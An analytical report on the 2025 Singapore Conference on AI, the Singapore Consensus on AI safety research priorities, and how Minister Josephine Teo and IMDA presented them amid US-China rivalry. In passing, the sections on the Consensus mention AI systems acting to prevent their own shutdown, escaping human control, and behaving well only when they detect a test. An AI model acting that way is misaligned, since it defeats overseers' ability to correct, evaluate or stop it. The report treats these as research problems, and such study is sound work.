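# How Josephine Teo presented the 2025 Singapore Conference on AI and the Singapore Consensus

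## The minister, the conference and the document

The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities lists research problems that its contributors think scientists should work on to make artificial intelligence (AI) safer. It came out of a one-day meeting in Singapore on 26 April 2025, which drew more than 100 researchers, company staff and officials. Singapore's government published it on 8 May. Josephine Teo, the country's Minister for Digital Development and Information, opened the meeting and a month later presented the document to ministers from other governments. She and her government have said that science leads and policy follows in this work, that it offers common ground for rival powers, and that it adds to the international summits on AI. Readers need to know who organised the meeting, what the document contains and which statements about it are Teo's own to judge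 those descriptions.

### Teo, her ministry and IMDA

Teo, born in 1968, belongs to the People's Action Party, which has governed Singapore since before independence. She worked in public agencies, including the Economic Development Board, which posted her to Suzhou in China, before entering Parliament in 2006. From 2009 to 2011 she ran Business China, an organisation that promotes economic and cultural ties between Singapore and China. She became Minister for Manpower in 2018 and took over the Ministry of Communications and Information in May 2021. That ministry became the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) in 2024. She is also the minister in charge of the Cyber Security Agency and of Smart Nation, the programme to digitise the country and its public services. She still held the digital portfolio in September 2026, when *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations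 to gain trust* (Lee, 2026) reported her view that AI may eventually need a safety regime like that of civil aviation.

MDDI's *Global Experts Identify Critical Questions of AI Development & Deployment at SCAI* (2023), a press release from before the ministry was renamed, lists the ministry's remit as information technology, cyber security, the media, the national library and archives, and the government's own information and public communication policies. The last item is relevant here because the ministry that supported the scientific meeting also sets policy on how the government talks to the public.

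The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), an agency under the ministry, organised the conference. IMDA promotes the digital economy and regulates part of it through licences and codes of practice, so it has an interest both in companies adopting AI and in the public trusting it.

### The first conference and its twelve questions

The 2025 meeting was the second Singapore Conference on AI, or SCAI. The first, on 4 to 6 December 2023, was called the Singapore Conference on AI for the Global Good. The government held it with the Topos Institute, a research organisation, and 42 delegates attended. Teo said they came from 16 countries.

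In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at the Singapore Conference* (2023), Teo told the delegates that AI conferences were "a dime a dozen" and that Singapore owed them an account of what it wanted from its own. She said it wanted to learn "to ask the right questions", including tough ones without easy answers. She compared the delegates to Albert Winsemius, the Dutch economist who advised Singapore for nearly a quarter of a century from 1960, but said the big difference was that Singapore also meant to contribute something to the world on AI. Her model was water recycling, where Singapore had learned membrane technology from the United States and later shared what it knew through a yearly international conference. She hoped SCAI would similarly grow into an international "brain trust", but called it an experiment and said nobody knew whether it would work.

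The delegates produced 12 "SCAI Questions", each with an explanation of why it mattered and possible indicators of progress. Some were directly about safety: how to make AI systems reliable, limit catastrophic risks and present harms, and establish sound methods for safety evaluation. Others were about how AI could transform education and help solve scientific problems, how to collect and share data across borders, and where to ensure fair competition. Teo said in 2025 that "many" of the questions revolved around governance and safety, which was fair, since roughly half of them do. The first conference had covered both AI's benefits and its dangers, but the second dropped the other questions and focused on technical safety.

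### The summits and the International AI Safety Report

Both conferences took place alongside a series of intergovernmental meetings usually called the AI summits. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, a month before the first SCAI. Seoul followed in 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Teo spoke on a panel in Paris. According to IMDA, Singapore endorsed the leaders' statement at the end of that summit. The United States and Britain declined to sign it.

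The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley meeting, reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI systems can do, what risks they pose and what methods exist for reducing those risks. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the international group of experts who write it, and 33 governments backed the edition launched around the Paris summit. A further edition followed in 2026. *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026) contains the transcript of a panel that February at which Teo answered questions about putting such science into practice. The drafters of the Singapore Consensus took the Safety Report as their starting point and listed what researchers should find out next.

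### The meeting of 26 April 2025

The second SCAI was subtitled International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety ("the Exchange"). It ran from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. on a Saturday, according to the programme in Smart Nation Singapore's *Singapore AI Research Week 2025* (2025). The organisers chose the date well, because many of the people IMDA wanted there already had a reason to be in Singapore. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main yearly gatherings of machine-learning researchers, was meeting in the city from 24 to 28 April, with some 8,500 participants by Teo's count.

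The date was also seven days before a general election. Teo was a candidate, leading her party's team in the Jalan Besar constituency, which it won with about 75% of the vote. She opened her speech by noting the timing, and said that citizens choose who governs them but not who shapes AI.

The Exchange was more than twice the size of the first conference. Singapore Conference on AI's *SCAI 2025* puts the attendance at "over 100 of the best global minds" from universities, industry and government, against 42 delegates in 2023. The participants came from 11 countries, fewer than the 16 that Teo gave for the first conference, though the two counts may have used different methods (for example, counting by nationality or by the employer's country). IMDA's page for the 2026 meeting wrongly dates the first Exchange to May 2025; the official programme, the speech and the Consensus all give 26 April.

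### What the Consensus contains

The Singapore Consensus (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) covers only technical research on general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots and software agents that can do a wide range of tasks. It leaves out research on AI policy and states that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient for safety. It follows the engineering principle of defence in depth, in which several layers of protection back each other up in case one fails, and groups the research into three areas.

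Risk assessment means estimating how likely and how severe a harm would be. One method that needs more work is the "uplift study", in which researchers give some people access to an AI system for a task, such as planning a cyberattack, and compare them with people who attempt it without that system. The difference in performance measures how much the AI adds to what a malicious person could already do. This is more informative than asking the model exam questions about hacking, since a model may know a lot and still be of little practical help, or the reverse. Risk assessment also includes work on measurement itself. Current tests of AI systems are often not standardised or repeatable, and they cannot yet rule out that a system has a given dangerous ability.

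The second area, development, covers specifying what a system should do, designing it to do that, and verifying that it does, so that it is trustworthy from the start. The science still has far to go, for example in making models resistant to tampering. Some developers release a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone who downloads them can train the model further, and a few dozen steps of training on harmful data are often enough to undo the best available safeguards. Song and colleagues' suggestions include changing what a model learns in its first phase of training and teaching it harmless but false information about dangerous subjects.

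Control, the third area, covers monitoring and intervention once a system is in use. Switching a system off is a research problem because the system may run on many machines at once, and one that is driving a car must hand the task to something else before it stops. A system capable enough to anticipate a shutdown might also act to prevent it, which the document treats separately, with other problems of controlling very powerful AI. Control also extends beyond single systems to tasks such as tracing AI-generated images, logging what AI agents do, and preparing institutions for accidents.

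Across all three areas, the Singapore Consensus identifies some "areas of mutual interest", topics on which competing companies or countries might gain by sharing results. It compares these competitors to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but cooperate on aviation safety information.

Contributors to the Singapore Consensus broadly agree on which problems deserve study, but not on how dangerous AI is. The drafters acknowledge this disagreement, citing the International AI Safety Report's finding that some experts think people are likely to lose control of advanced AI within several years, while others find this implausible. The document does not rank the topics, although its title refers to priorities, so a funder with money for one project would still have to choose among them.

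### How it was drafted

The text began as a consultation draft by an eight-member Expert Planning Committee: Bengio and Tegan Maharaj of the Mila institute in Montreal, Dawn Song and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Max Tegmark of MIT, Xue Lan and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, and Luke Ong of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. They drew on the International AI Safety Report and 13 other documents that set out research problems or classify risks. These included publications from the AI companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Britain's AI safety institute (a public body that tests advanced models and studies their risks) and the US standards agency NIST. The draft went to all participants, who commented in writing and in person, and several rounds of revision followed.

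Five people coordinated the writing. Three were researchers: Tegmark, Stephen Casper of MIT and Sören Mindermann of Mila, who also worked on the International AI Safety Report. The other two, Vanessa Wilfred and Wan Sie Lee, were from IMDA, so officials of the host government were involved in the text as well as the logistics. It is impossible to tell from a list of names how much they shaped the content, and most of the research topics were already in the scientific literature that the committee compiled.

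The Consensus is not binding. No government signed it, and it sets no deadlines and commits no money. Its contributors speak as individuals, so a researcher from OpenAI or an official from Japan's AI safety institute who took part did not commit either organisation to anything. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes itself as a "living document" that remains open to comments. A second version followed in 2026, and Teo opened another Exchange on 18 May that year.

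### Whose words are whose

Four statements from the spring of 2025 carry most of what the government said about the meeting and its result.

- 26 April: Teo's speech to the participants, published as *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI* (2025). These are her own words.
- 8 May: the press release with which IMDA (2025) announced the Consensus. These are the agency's words.
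- 28 May: Teo's address to Singapore's yearly technology summit, *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at ATxSummit 2025*. Her own words again.
- 28 May, later the same day: *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Government-to-Government Roundtable* (2025), which Teo released as chair of a closed meeting of ministers and senior officials from 18 countries and international organisations. It appeared under her name but reports what the participants as a group discussed and agreed.

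In her April speech, Teo asked the participants to "co-create a roadmap for global AI safety research". She did not mention the Singapore Consensus, which did not yet exist in final form. The speech is therefore good evidence of what she wanted from the day, but not of what she thought of the outcome. The evidence for that is her ATxSummit address, in which she named the Consensus and said it would be the basis of that afternoon's ministerial roundtable.

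Several searches failed to find the full text of the 8 May release, so it is unclear whether it quotes Teo. The regulatory news service MLex summarised the release the same day in *Global AI experts chart roadmap for AI safety in Singapore-led consensus* (2025), which does not quote her but mentions the plan to present the document to digital ministers later that month. Without the full text, this report cannot safely treat anything in the release as Teo's own description of the Consensus.

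Later official texts were bolder than hers. In June, IMDA's *Asia Tech x Singapore 2025 Recap* (2025) listed the Consensus among the ways Singapore "has been influencing global norms for AI". IMDA officials went further in *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article for the OECD's AI policy site, writing that the Consensus "reflects shared priorities of over 100 AI experts from 11 countries". The document itself makes the narrower claim that more than 100 participants attended for discussion and feedback, and that the text was designed to draw together points of broad agreement. The officials' wording blurs the difference between commenting on a draft and endorsing every item in the final version.

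## The claim that science leads and policy follows

The phrase "science leads and policy follows" summarises an argument that Teo made to the participants on 26 April 2025 and has since stated less strictly. The phrase itself appears in neither of her 2025 speeches.

### The argument of the April speech

Teo said that Singapore has long held high standards in aviation, health care and financial regulation, and that it approaches AI on the same principle of allowing innovation while putting guardrails in place to manage the risks. But unlike the science in those sectors, she said, the science of AI safety "is still in its early stages", so research had to come first.

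She then argued that research often fails to reach the policy discussions where it is most needed. She blamed weak connections between researchers and policymakers rather than irrelevant research. She presented the meeting as a remedy, where researchers, companies and officials would together draw up a roadmap for safety research that would feed into a roundtable of digital ministers a month later. She thanked all eight members of the planning committee, including Bengio and Tegmark, and praised the "intellectual rigour" they had brought to the programme.

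In this speech, Teo spoke of "bridging" the gap between research and policy, and hoped the day's work would "serve as a bridge to policy discussions". Both times she meant a link between researchers and policymakers. Readers who think of Singapore as a go-between for Washington and Beijing could easily take her to mean a link between rival countries.

There is a good case for putting research first. A regulator can require an aircraft wing to withstand a certain load because engineers know how to measure the load and what happens when it exceeds the limit. Nobody has an equally reliable test for whether an AI agent will misuse its access to a company's computers. If a government writes a rule without such a test, the rule may impose costs on companies without making anyone safer. Teo made this point in February 2026, when she warned that badly targeted requirements could give citizens "a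 false promise" of protection.

I am less sure that "research comes first" follows from "the science is young", since young science can also be a reason for caution.

In medicine, one of Teo's own comparisons, a company generally may not sell a new drug until trials show that it is safe and works. Her argument did not require AI developers to provide similar evidence before releasing their products.

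Singapore had also made policy without waiting for the science. In the same speech, Teo listed a governance framework from 2019, a later version for generative AI, a guide for the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and a pilot scheme that matched companies with firms able to test their AI applications. Nearly all of this was guidance and testing, which a government can revise easily when the evidence changes. That is compatible with her argument, but it means policy and research were already developing at the same time.

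### What the ministers did with the roadmap

On the morning of 28 May, Teo told the ATxSummit that the Consensus would shape that afternoon's roundtable and her and her colleagues' thinking on policy. She also said the government's general position was that good governance encourages innovation, because people adopt a technology more readily when they know that protections exist. She said safety science still has "quite some way to go", so Singapore takes what she called a practical, risk-based approach, using frameworks and testing tools in most areas and law where there is a clear gap. As an example of such a law, she cited the one against malicious AI-generated deepfakes in elections.

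At the roundtable, technical experts presented the three research areas of the Consensus to the ministers and officials from 18 countries and international organisations. In her summary as chair, Teo reported that the participants saw a pressing need to understand AI and its risks, and wanted industry and universities to do joint research with government funding. They "acknowledged" the Consensus as an important document for future conversations. They also discussed practical next steps, including impact assessments, incident reporting, help for countries with fewer resources, and digital literacy.

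The summary contains no specific commitment. Teo wrote of "a strong commitment to international collaboration", but she named no country that had promised anything, and no sum of money, deadline or body to follow up. "Acknowledged" is also a weaker word than "endorsed" or "adopted". Still, the roundtable put the research in front of ministers, roughly as she had said in April it would, and she had not promised that they would decide anything.

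Her officials at IMDA claimed more in their June recap, where they wrote that the Consensus "translates research into policies". This is wrong, since the drafters had left policy research out. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, also by IMDA officials, describes the Consensus more carefully, as a "science-driven path forward" and a tool for governments that want to build safety into their AI strategies, but also as the beginning of a dialogue and "not an endpoint".

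Singapore has since promoted incident reporting most prominently among the practical steps on the ministers' list. In October 2026 Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed an international pilot in which countries would agree on categories of AI incident and securely share information about them, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). He wanted it to cover near misses as well as actual harm, as aviation does. This is weak evidence that ideas from the Exchange reach policy, because incident reporting was a familiar idea long before the roundtable and Wong's pilot is so far only a proposal.

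### From science to tools

Teo returned to the subject in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, when a moderator asked her what turning safety science into usable tools looks like. She replied that policymakers must ultimately produce "operable guardrails", which very often means standards, regulations and laws. She compared AI to a couch from IKEA, which the shop has jumped on thousands of times so that parents need not test it themselves. Like those parents, AI users are poorly placed to impose safety conditions on what they buy. She said governments must therefore work out where to make requirements mandatory and where industry could act through other means, such as insurance.

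Teo said it is more practical to use the available toolkits, recognise their shortcomings and invest in better ones than to wait for perfect tests. She said Singapore wants to move quickly where the necessary action is clear, and gave the example of a law passed in 2025 that requires online services to remove harmful images once someone has notified them. Parliament could pass that law without any advance in AI safety research because the harm was clear and the services could remove the images.

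Asked who should evaluate AI systems, Teo argued that cooperation in ASEAN should begin with "near and present dangers", particularly harmful images and cyberattacks. Otherwise, she said, the conversation might feel too theoretical and she would risk losing her fellow ministers' attention. This is sensible politics, but it reverses the order of the April speech, because the worries of voters and ministers determine which problems come first and researchers then supply the tests.

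At a United Nations panel the same day, Teo described influence in both directions, saying that "science informs governance and governance sharpens science" (*Closing Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at the United Nations Office*, 2026). She said that countries now largely agree on principles such as transparency and fairness, and that the hard part is putting them into practice, which requires evaluation methods that work under different legal systems. She also cited a $1 billion national plan for AI research. Responsible AI is one part of that plan, so we can't tell from the total how much Singapore spends on safety.

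Teo has used aviation to make several points. In April 2025 she cited it as an example of the high standards Singapore already kept. In New Delhi she used it to explain why a small country should care about technology it does not make. Singapore owns neither Boeing nor Airbus, but its air hub depends on how safely others build, maintain and direct aircraft. By September 2026, when the heads of several AI companies were calling for a slowdown, she was using aviation as a model for how AI should be governed in future. Lee reported a LinkedIn post in which Teo wrote that thousands of standards and regulations keep passengers safe, that nobody would board without them, and that "in time to come, we will need similar set-ups for AI".

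The comparison with aviation implies a stricter standard than her policy does. An airline must have its aircraft certified before it sells tickets, whereas Teo proposed to build AI's safeguards "alongside adoption". By May 2025 about 50,000 Singaporean public officers, a third of the total, were already using an in-house version of ChatGPT every month. In her defence, airlines carried passengers for years before modern certification existed, and many of aviation's rules followed crashes. That history is less reassuring if a single AI failure could do far more damage than a plane crash.

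Her posts of 2 October 2026 come closest to the original claim. She wrote that testing and observing powerful models supplies "the essential evidence" for deciding which safeguards are necessary and what limits to set, according to *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore's multi-layered approach* (Chee, 2026). She added that safeguards and human oversight should be stronger where an AI system's actions could have a bigger impact. IMDA's framework for AI agents, launched in January 2026, already advises organisations to monitor what agents do and to require human approval for high-risk tasks.

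Four days after those posts, Teo said that Singapore was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026). AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reported that in November her ministry's Jasmin Lau told Parliament that work on safeguards and standards for AI agents was continuing. Eighteen months after the April speech, policy was following the science, but stronger measures were still in preparation.

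### How far scientists led

Scientists had strong control over the content of the Consensus, since the committee that wrote the first draft came entirely from universities and research institutes. The government controlled much of the rest. IMDA organised the meeting and helped coordinate the writing, and Teo announced where the result would go before the participants had discussed it. According to the conference's published list, seven of the individual contributors worked for her ministry, IMDA or the Cyber Security Agency. Others worked for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, companies that would have to follow future rules.

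Shared wording suggests that the scientific and official texts were close. The Singapore Consensus says in its introduction that a trusted ecosystem helps people "embrace AI with confidence" and leaves "maximal space for innovation". Three weeks later, in her chair's summary, Teo wrote of helping citizens "embrace AI with confidence" with "optimal room for business innovation". She may have borrowed from the Consensus, or the IMDA coordinators may have brought the government's language into the draft. Either way, the scientists put their names to a text that presented safety partly as a way to get people to use AI.

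Tegmark credited the government with the political message, telling Euronews (2025) that it had been "clever to say yes, there is an agreement". So it is fair to say scientists led on the substance, while the government decided that there should be a consensus and what to do with it.

Officials took a larger formal role in the second version. The 14-member steering committee for *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) included Lee Wan Sie of IMDA, who had been a writing coordinator the year before. IMDA also provided two of the seven writing coordinators and four of the seven secretariat members, but none of the three lead writers.

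A larger problem for the claim is that researchers can agree on what to study and still disagree about policy. Two researchers may both want safeguards that people cannot remove from a downloadable model. One may conclude that companies should not release powerful models until such safeguards exist, and the other that the benefits of release justify the risk in the meantime. They can support the same research agenda while disagreeing about how large the danger is and who should bear it. A minister can learn from the agenda what researchers do not yet know, but she still has to choose between the two policies.

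In 2026, Bengio and colleagues tried to connect the science more closely to policy. They wrote that their work was "not a policy document", but added a note that sorts the research by seven policy areas, from cyberattacks to mental health. For each area, the note explains what is at stake and which research is most urgent, but it does not recommend laws.

They also wrote that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, which weakens the April argument. Better methods would not be enough, in their view, without stronger incentives and accountability to make developers use them. On sexual abuse images of children, for example, they judged the science comparatively mature and saw standards and adoption as the main obstacle. Governments could remove that obstacle, but more research will not. Teo's case for putting research first is therefore much stronger for dangers that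 nobody can yet measure, such as an AI system that behaves well only when it detects a test, than for harms that developers already know how to reduce.

### Safety and the AI hub

Singapore also has a commercial reason to care about safety, because it wants to be a leading hub where companies, researchers and investors come to build AI systems. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, Teo (2026) said that Singapore cannot outspend the biggest spenders, so it will compete on trust. She described safety as not "a brake on innovation, but a vital aspect of our value proposition".

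She reasoned that businesses, public agencies and citizens will build AI into important systems only if they trust it. A company choosing a site for a research centre should consider stability and good governance as well as talent and infrastructure. A trusted hub "may ultimately become more attractive than a purely fast-moving one". If she is right, the hub's interests match the public's. The commercial motive also makes the policy more believable, since a government is more likely to keep up a policy that brings in business.

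The scheme she announced in that speech serves both purposes. It accredits private firms that test AI applications, so that companies buying tests know which firms to trust. Under the terms in AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, accreditation is free and lasts 12 months, and applicants must commit to business activity in Singapore. The foundation, a subsidiary of IMDA, offers to introduce accredited firms to potential customers. It also warns that accreditation does not guarantee that a tested system is safe, and that the tests do not cover emergent risks or later changes to the system. The Economic Development Board, which courts foreign investors, carried the news on its site in *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026).

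The safety aim may still be sincere, but the aim of being a hub may not always serve it, because a hub profits from the safety that its customers notice. A bank will pay to know that its chatbot does not leak account details. It has much less reason to pay for research on whether a future system might escape human control, since most of the harm would fall on other people. Teo mentioned loss of control in the speech and said there had been offers to fund the research priorities in the Consensus, but she did not say who had made them or how much they were worth.

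Her reply would be weakened if the government put investment ahead of safety, for instance by dropping a requirement because a large AI company objected. It would also be weakened if an accreditation scheme turned almost nobody down, or if the government put AI agents into hospitals or power stations before the safeguards under study were ready. The law on harmful images is some evidence in her favour, since it imposes duties on online services that had denied responsibility for the content, but those services are not the main customers of an AI hub. Binding rules for high-risk uses would be a harder test, because the costs would fall on the developers and businesses that Singapore is trying to attract.

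## The claim that Singapore brings rivals together

Singapore's plan to host AI developers from around the world depends on good relations with both the United States and China, the two main rivals in the field. Some participants in the 2025 Exchange presented the meeting as a sign that such rivals could still cooperate on safety. Teo did not present it that way when she opened it in April. She mentioned each country once, in a list of what Singapore had already done. It had worked with "partners like the US" to align approaches to governance, and AI safety had been one focus of a Digital Policy Dialogue with China the year before. She used the word "bridge" in that speech to describe a link from research to policy.

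### Who called the meeting common ground

Xue Lan, the Tsinghua University dean who helped plan the Exchange, came closest to claiming that Singapore brings rivals together. He said that in "an era of geopolitical fragmentation", the Consensus was "a promising sign that the global community is coming together". Davies reported his statement in *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash* on the day the Consensus came out.

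Tegmark, another of the planners, explained to Davies why rivals might cooperate. Companies could share their safety concerns without sharing "their secret sauce", he said, and rival governments "don't want nuclear blow-ups in opposing countries". (A pull quote in the article credits the nuclear line to Xue, but the text gives it to Tegmark.)

The nuclear comparison suits AI failures that would hurt everyone, such as a system that escapes its developer's control and spreads across borders, but it suits other dangers less well. A government that wants AI to find weaknesses in a rival's computer networks has a reason to keep its methods, and perhaps its tests, secret. In the second version of the Consensus, Bengio and colleagues wrote only that research on managing AI's risks is "often" an area of mutual interest, "at least outside areas of sensitive intellectual property".

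The organisers used blander language than Xue. Singapore Conference on AI's *About SCAI 2025* attributes the meeting to a need for "global discussions and technical collaborations", and Song and colleagues wrote of "bringing together AI scientists across geographies". Davies made a stronger claim, reporting that "leaders from 11 countries, including the US, China, and the EU" attended. That makes the meeting sound like a summit, but the contributors spoke only for themselves.

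### Teo's case for a small country

Teo said in April 2025 that in an election, citizens choose who makes decisions for them, but with AI they will be "at the receiving end" without much say over who shapes it. She conceded that Singapore might not design the most advanced chips, build the most sophisticated models or have the widest range of applications. But she said it could still choose to "contribute constructively and not just comment from the sidelines", and to give governance as much priority as adoption.

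Hosting a research meeting is a sensible contribution for a country in that position. It costs little compared with building a leading model, and it lets Singapore's officials be heard by people who build such models. But it does not give citizens the choice that Teo said they lack, and the companies that attended remained free to ignore everything in the document.

Teo developed the argument further in her May 2026 speech. She listed over-dependence among her four main concerns, because a few companies and countries hold most of the advanced capability and others may come to rely on systems that they "do not control and cannot fully inspect". When such a system fails, she said, policymakers may not even know who decided on the rights to use it. She said smaller countries could not shape AI alone but could influence international norms together, and should not be "merely passive consumers"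 of other countries' technology. She was arguing for small states to act together, which is a different aim from reconciling large ones.

Teo made her broadest appeal for cooperation at the end of her ATxSummit address, telling an audience that included foreign ministers, "We are not in a race against each other." She said the race was against people who abuse AI and "against powerful incentives to take excessive risks". Earlier in the address, she had said that countries could take different approaches to governance without being at odds. As an example of practical alignment, she announced that Singapore had mapped its AI testing framework onto one from NIST, the US standards agency, so that companies working in both countries could meet their obligations more easily.

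The line about the race is wrong as a description of the world. Song and colleagues had acknowledged three weeks earlier that companies and nations "often compete" on AI. The line makes more sense as an appeal, but even then the two races are hard to separate, because the fear that a competitor will get there first is one of the strongest incentives to take excessive risks. Anyone who wants to weaken that incentive has to deal with the rivalry.

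Teo has been less idealistic when asked directly about the United States and China. In New Delhi in February 2026, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, asked her how Singapore navigates a world that some see as "balkanised" between the two. Teo (2026), in *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at the Fireside Chat on AI*, replied that Singapore must remain a "trusted node". She meant that other countries can let Singapore's companies and people use their most sophisticated technology because Singapore will not abuse it and keeps the risk of misuse low. To stay trusted, she said, Singapore has to be consistent, and it is consistent in "being pro-Singapore". Its choices sometimes align with one country and sometimes with another.

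Teo's answer was about Singapore's access to what the two powers supply, and she did not offer to mediate between them. To be a trusted node, Singapore needs each power to be confident enough to keep supplying it, but it doesn't need them to speak to each other. It may well want them to talk, since a split would force it to choose between suppliers.

She has also been wary of the word "neutral". In September 2025, a moderator suggested that Singapore benefits from neutrality, citing the AI company Manus, which had moved there because it no longer wanted to be seen as Chinese. Teo (2025) answered in *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at the panel discussion* that "it is not just a case of neutrality", and that companies also look for infrastructure, skilled workers and respect for intellectual property.

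Teo gave other countries similar advice at a summit in Jakarta in June 2026. She said it matters more whether a technology offers the right combination of performance, affordability, security and resilience than "whether this comes from country A or country B". According to AsiaOne's *Choose value over origin* (2026), she defined AI sovereignty as the autonomy to make smart choices, and recommended a mix of suppliers so that no country or business depends on only one.

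### Who came in 2025 and 2026

The contributor lists are the best evidence of whether rivals met. They give each person's employer, which may be based in a different country from the one where the person works or holds citizenship.

| | Song and colleagues, 2025 | Bengio and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 11 | 13 |
| Planning or steering committee | 8 members: 3 at American institutions, 2 at Chinese ones | 14 members: 4 at American institutions, 5 at Chinese ones |
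| American-owned developers of leading models | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Chinese technology companies | None | Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei, RealAI |
| US federal bodies | None | None |

In 2025 the American side was strong in companies and the Chinese side in universities and research institutes. Tsinghua University alone supplied eight contributors, including the two on the planning committee. Others came from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. These are serious institutions, and several have close ties to the Chinese state. But none of China's large technology companies appeared on the list, so a researcher from OpenAI could exchange views with a professor from Beijing but not with a counterpart at a competing Chinese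 company.

That changed in 2026, when staff from Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei joined staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. The change matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Bengio and colleagues called the misuse of these models a matter of shared international interest, because the risks spread across borders and nobody can recall the weights after release. Alibaba publishes such models, so its staff can say which safeguards a developer would realistically build in.

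The 2026 contributors also produced a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents. It sets out ten principles, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs and making sure people can interrupt it. For each, it describes the governance context in several jurisdictions, including the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union. The work is modest, but a company that sells agents in more than one of those markets could use it.

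Governments took part much less evenly. People from the EU's AI Office and the AI safety institutes of Britain, Japan and South Korea contributed in both years. Chinese contributors in 2026 included two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the country's industry ministry. The only American government office represented in 2025 was New York City's Office of Technology and Innovation, and in 2026 there was none. American companies and scientists were therefore talking to Chinese ones, but the American federal government was not among the contributors in either year.

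Even full attendance would not have amounted to an agreement between states. The ministers and officials who discussed the Consensus in May 2025 recognised the Exchange as "a vital channel for global dialogue" and the document as important for future conversations among governments, but Teo's summary of their meeting contains no specific commitment. A year later, Bengio and colleagues were still arguing to governments that it was in the interest of the AI powers' leaders to agree on sharing information and research.

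Scientists can still make such an agreement easier to reach. If American and Chinese researchers accept the same test for whether a model can help someone build a weapon, their governments have one less thing to argue about. The Consensus identifies risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which a developer must act, as a topic on which even competitors might cooperate. But in AI, Washington and Beijing mainly quarrel over who gets the chips and who leads, and a shared technical research agenda does not settle either question.

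### Pax Silica and WAICO

While the researchers were meeting, both powers were building their own groups. The American group, Pax Silica, is a coalition on technology supply chains. Chng Kai Fong, a senior official from Teo's ministry, attended its first summit in Washington on 12 December 2025. Two days later, MDDI (2025) listed Singapore as a signatory of a non-binding declaration, along with Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and the United States.

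The ministry described Pax Silica in terms of investment and economic security, without mentioning China. Louis Chua, an opposition member of parliament, asked what Singapore was contributing, which of its companies were involved and how the government would measure success. MDDI (2026) did not specify any contribution, company or target in its reply. It said that taking part was in line with Singapore's policy of cooperating with partners "on the basis of mutual benefit", and that advanced manufacturing and AI infrastructure were key industries for the country.

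Staff from the Chinese companies Huawei and Alibaba still contributed to the second Exchange in May 2026, five months after Singapore had signed the declaration. This is probably the best evidence that Singapore can work with one side without losing the other, at least on safety research.

China's group is the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil, Cuba and 12 Asian states, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). China also invited Singapore, but joining carried a risk. 商傳媒's *新加坡擬入中國主導AI組織 專家憂恐引美國科技制裁報復* (2026), a Taiwanese article compiled from foreign press reports, cites a Reuters report that Washington was preparing to make more than a dozen countries choose between joining the Chinese framework and keeping their place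 in Pax Silica. At the time, only Kazakhstan belonged to both.

Southeast Asian countries had already joined different groups. Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia and Myanmar signed up to WAICO at its founding, while Singapore and the Philippines were the only Southeast Asian members of Pax Silica. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian told reporters that joining WAICO could give Singapore more say over AI standards if the organisation proved substantive and independent. 商傳媒 also reports that Miguel Alberto Gomez of the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy thought joining could reduce Singapore's dependence on the United States and its partners.

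In her answer to Parliament on 9 September, published by MDDI (2026), Teo confirmed the invitation and said that Singapore would consider it "alongside our broader engagements with China" and other international initiatives. She said that Southeast Asian governments had no common position on either group, and that it was "less meaningful to make one-to-one comparisons" between initiatives that serve different purposes. She said the overall relationship with each partner was what mattered, and pointed out that Singapore has a Cyber Dialogue with the United States and a Digital Policy Dialogue with China.

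The reply kept both options open, presumably as intended. If Washington insists on a choice, though, Teo will have to make the comparison she called less meaningful. The reply also shows that Singapore conducts much of its diplomacy with Washington and Beijing separately, and neither dialogue brings the two powers together. Teo did mention one body with members from both, a commission on AI set up by the UN's telecommunications agency, of which she is a founding member.

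### The chip restrictions of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced that exporters would need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The rule is meant to stop China from getting chips through third countries or using them remotely in foreign data centres (Ng, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*, 2026). Chips for companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if they meet reporting requirements, according to Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026).

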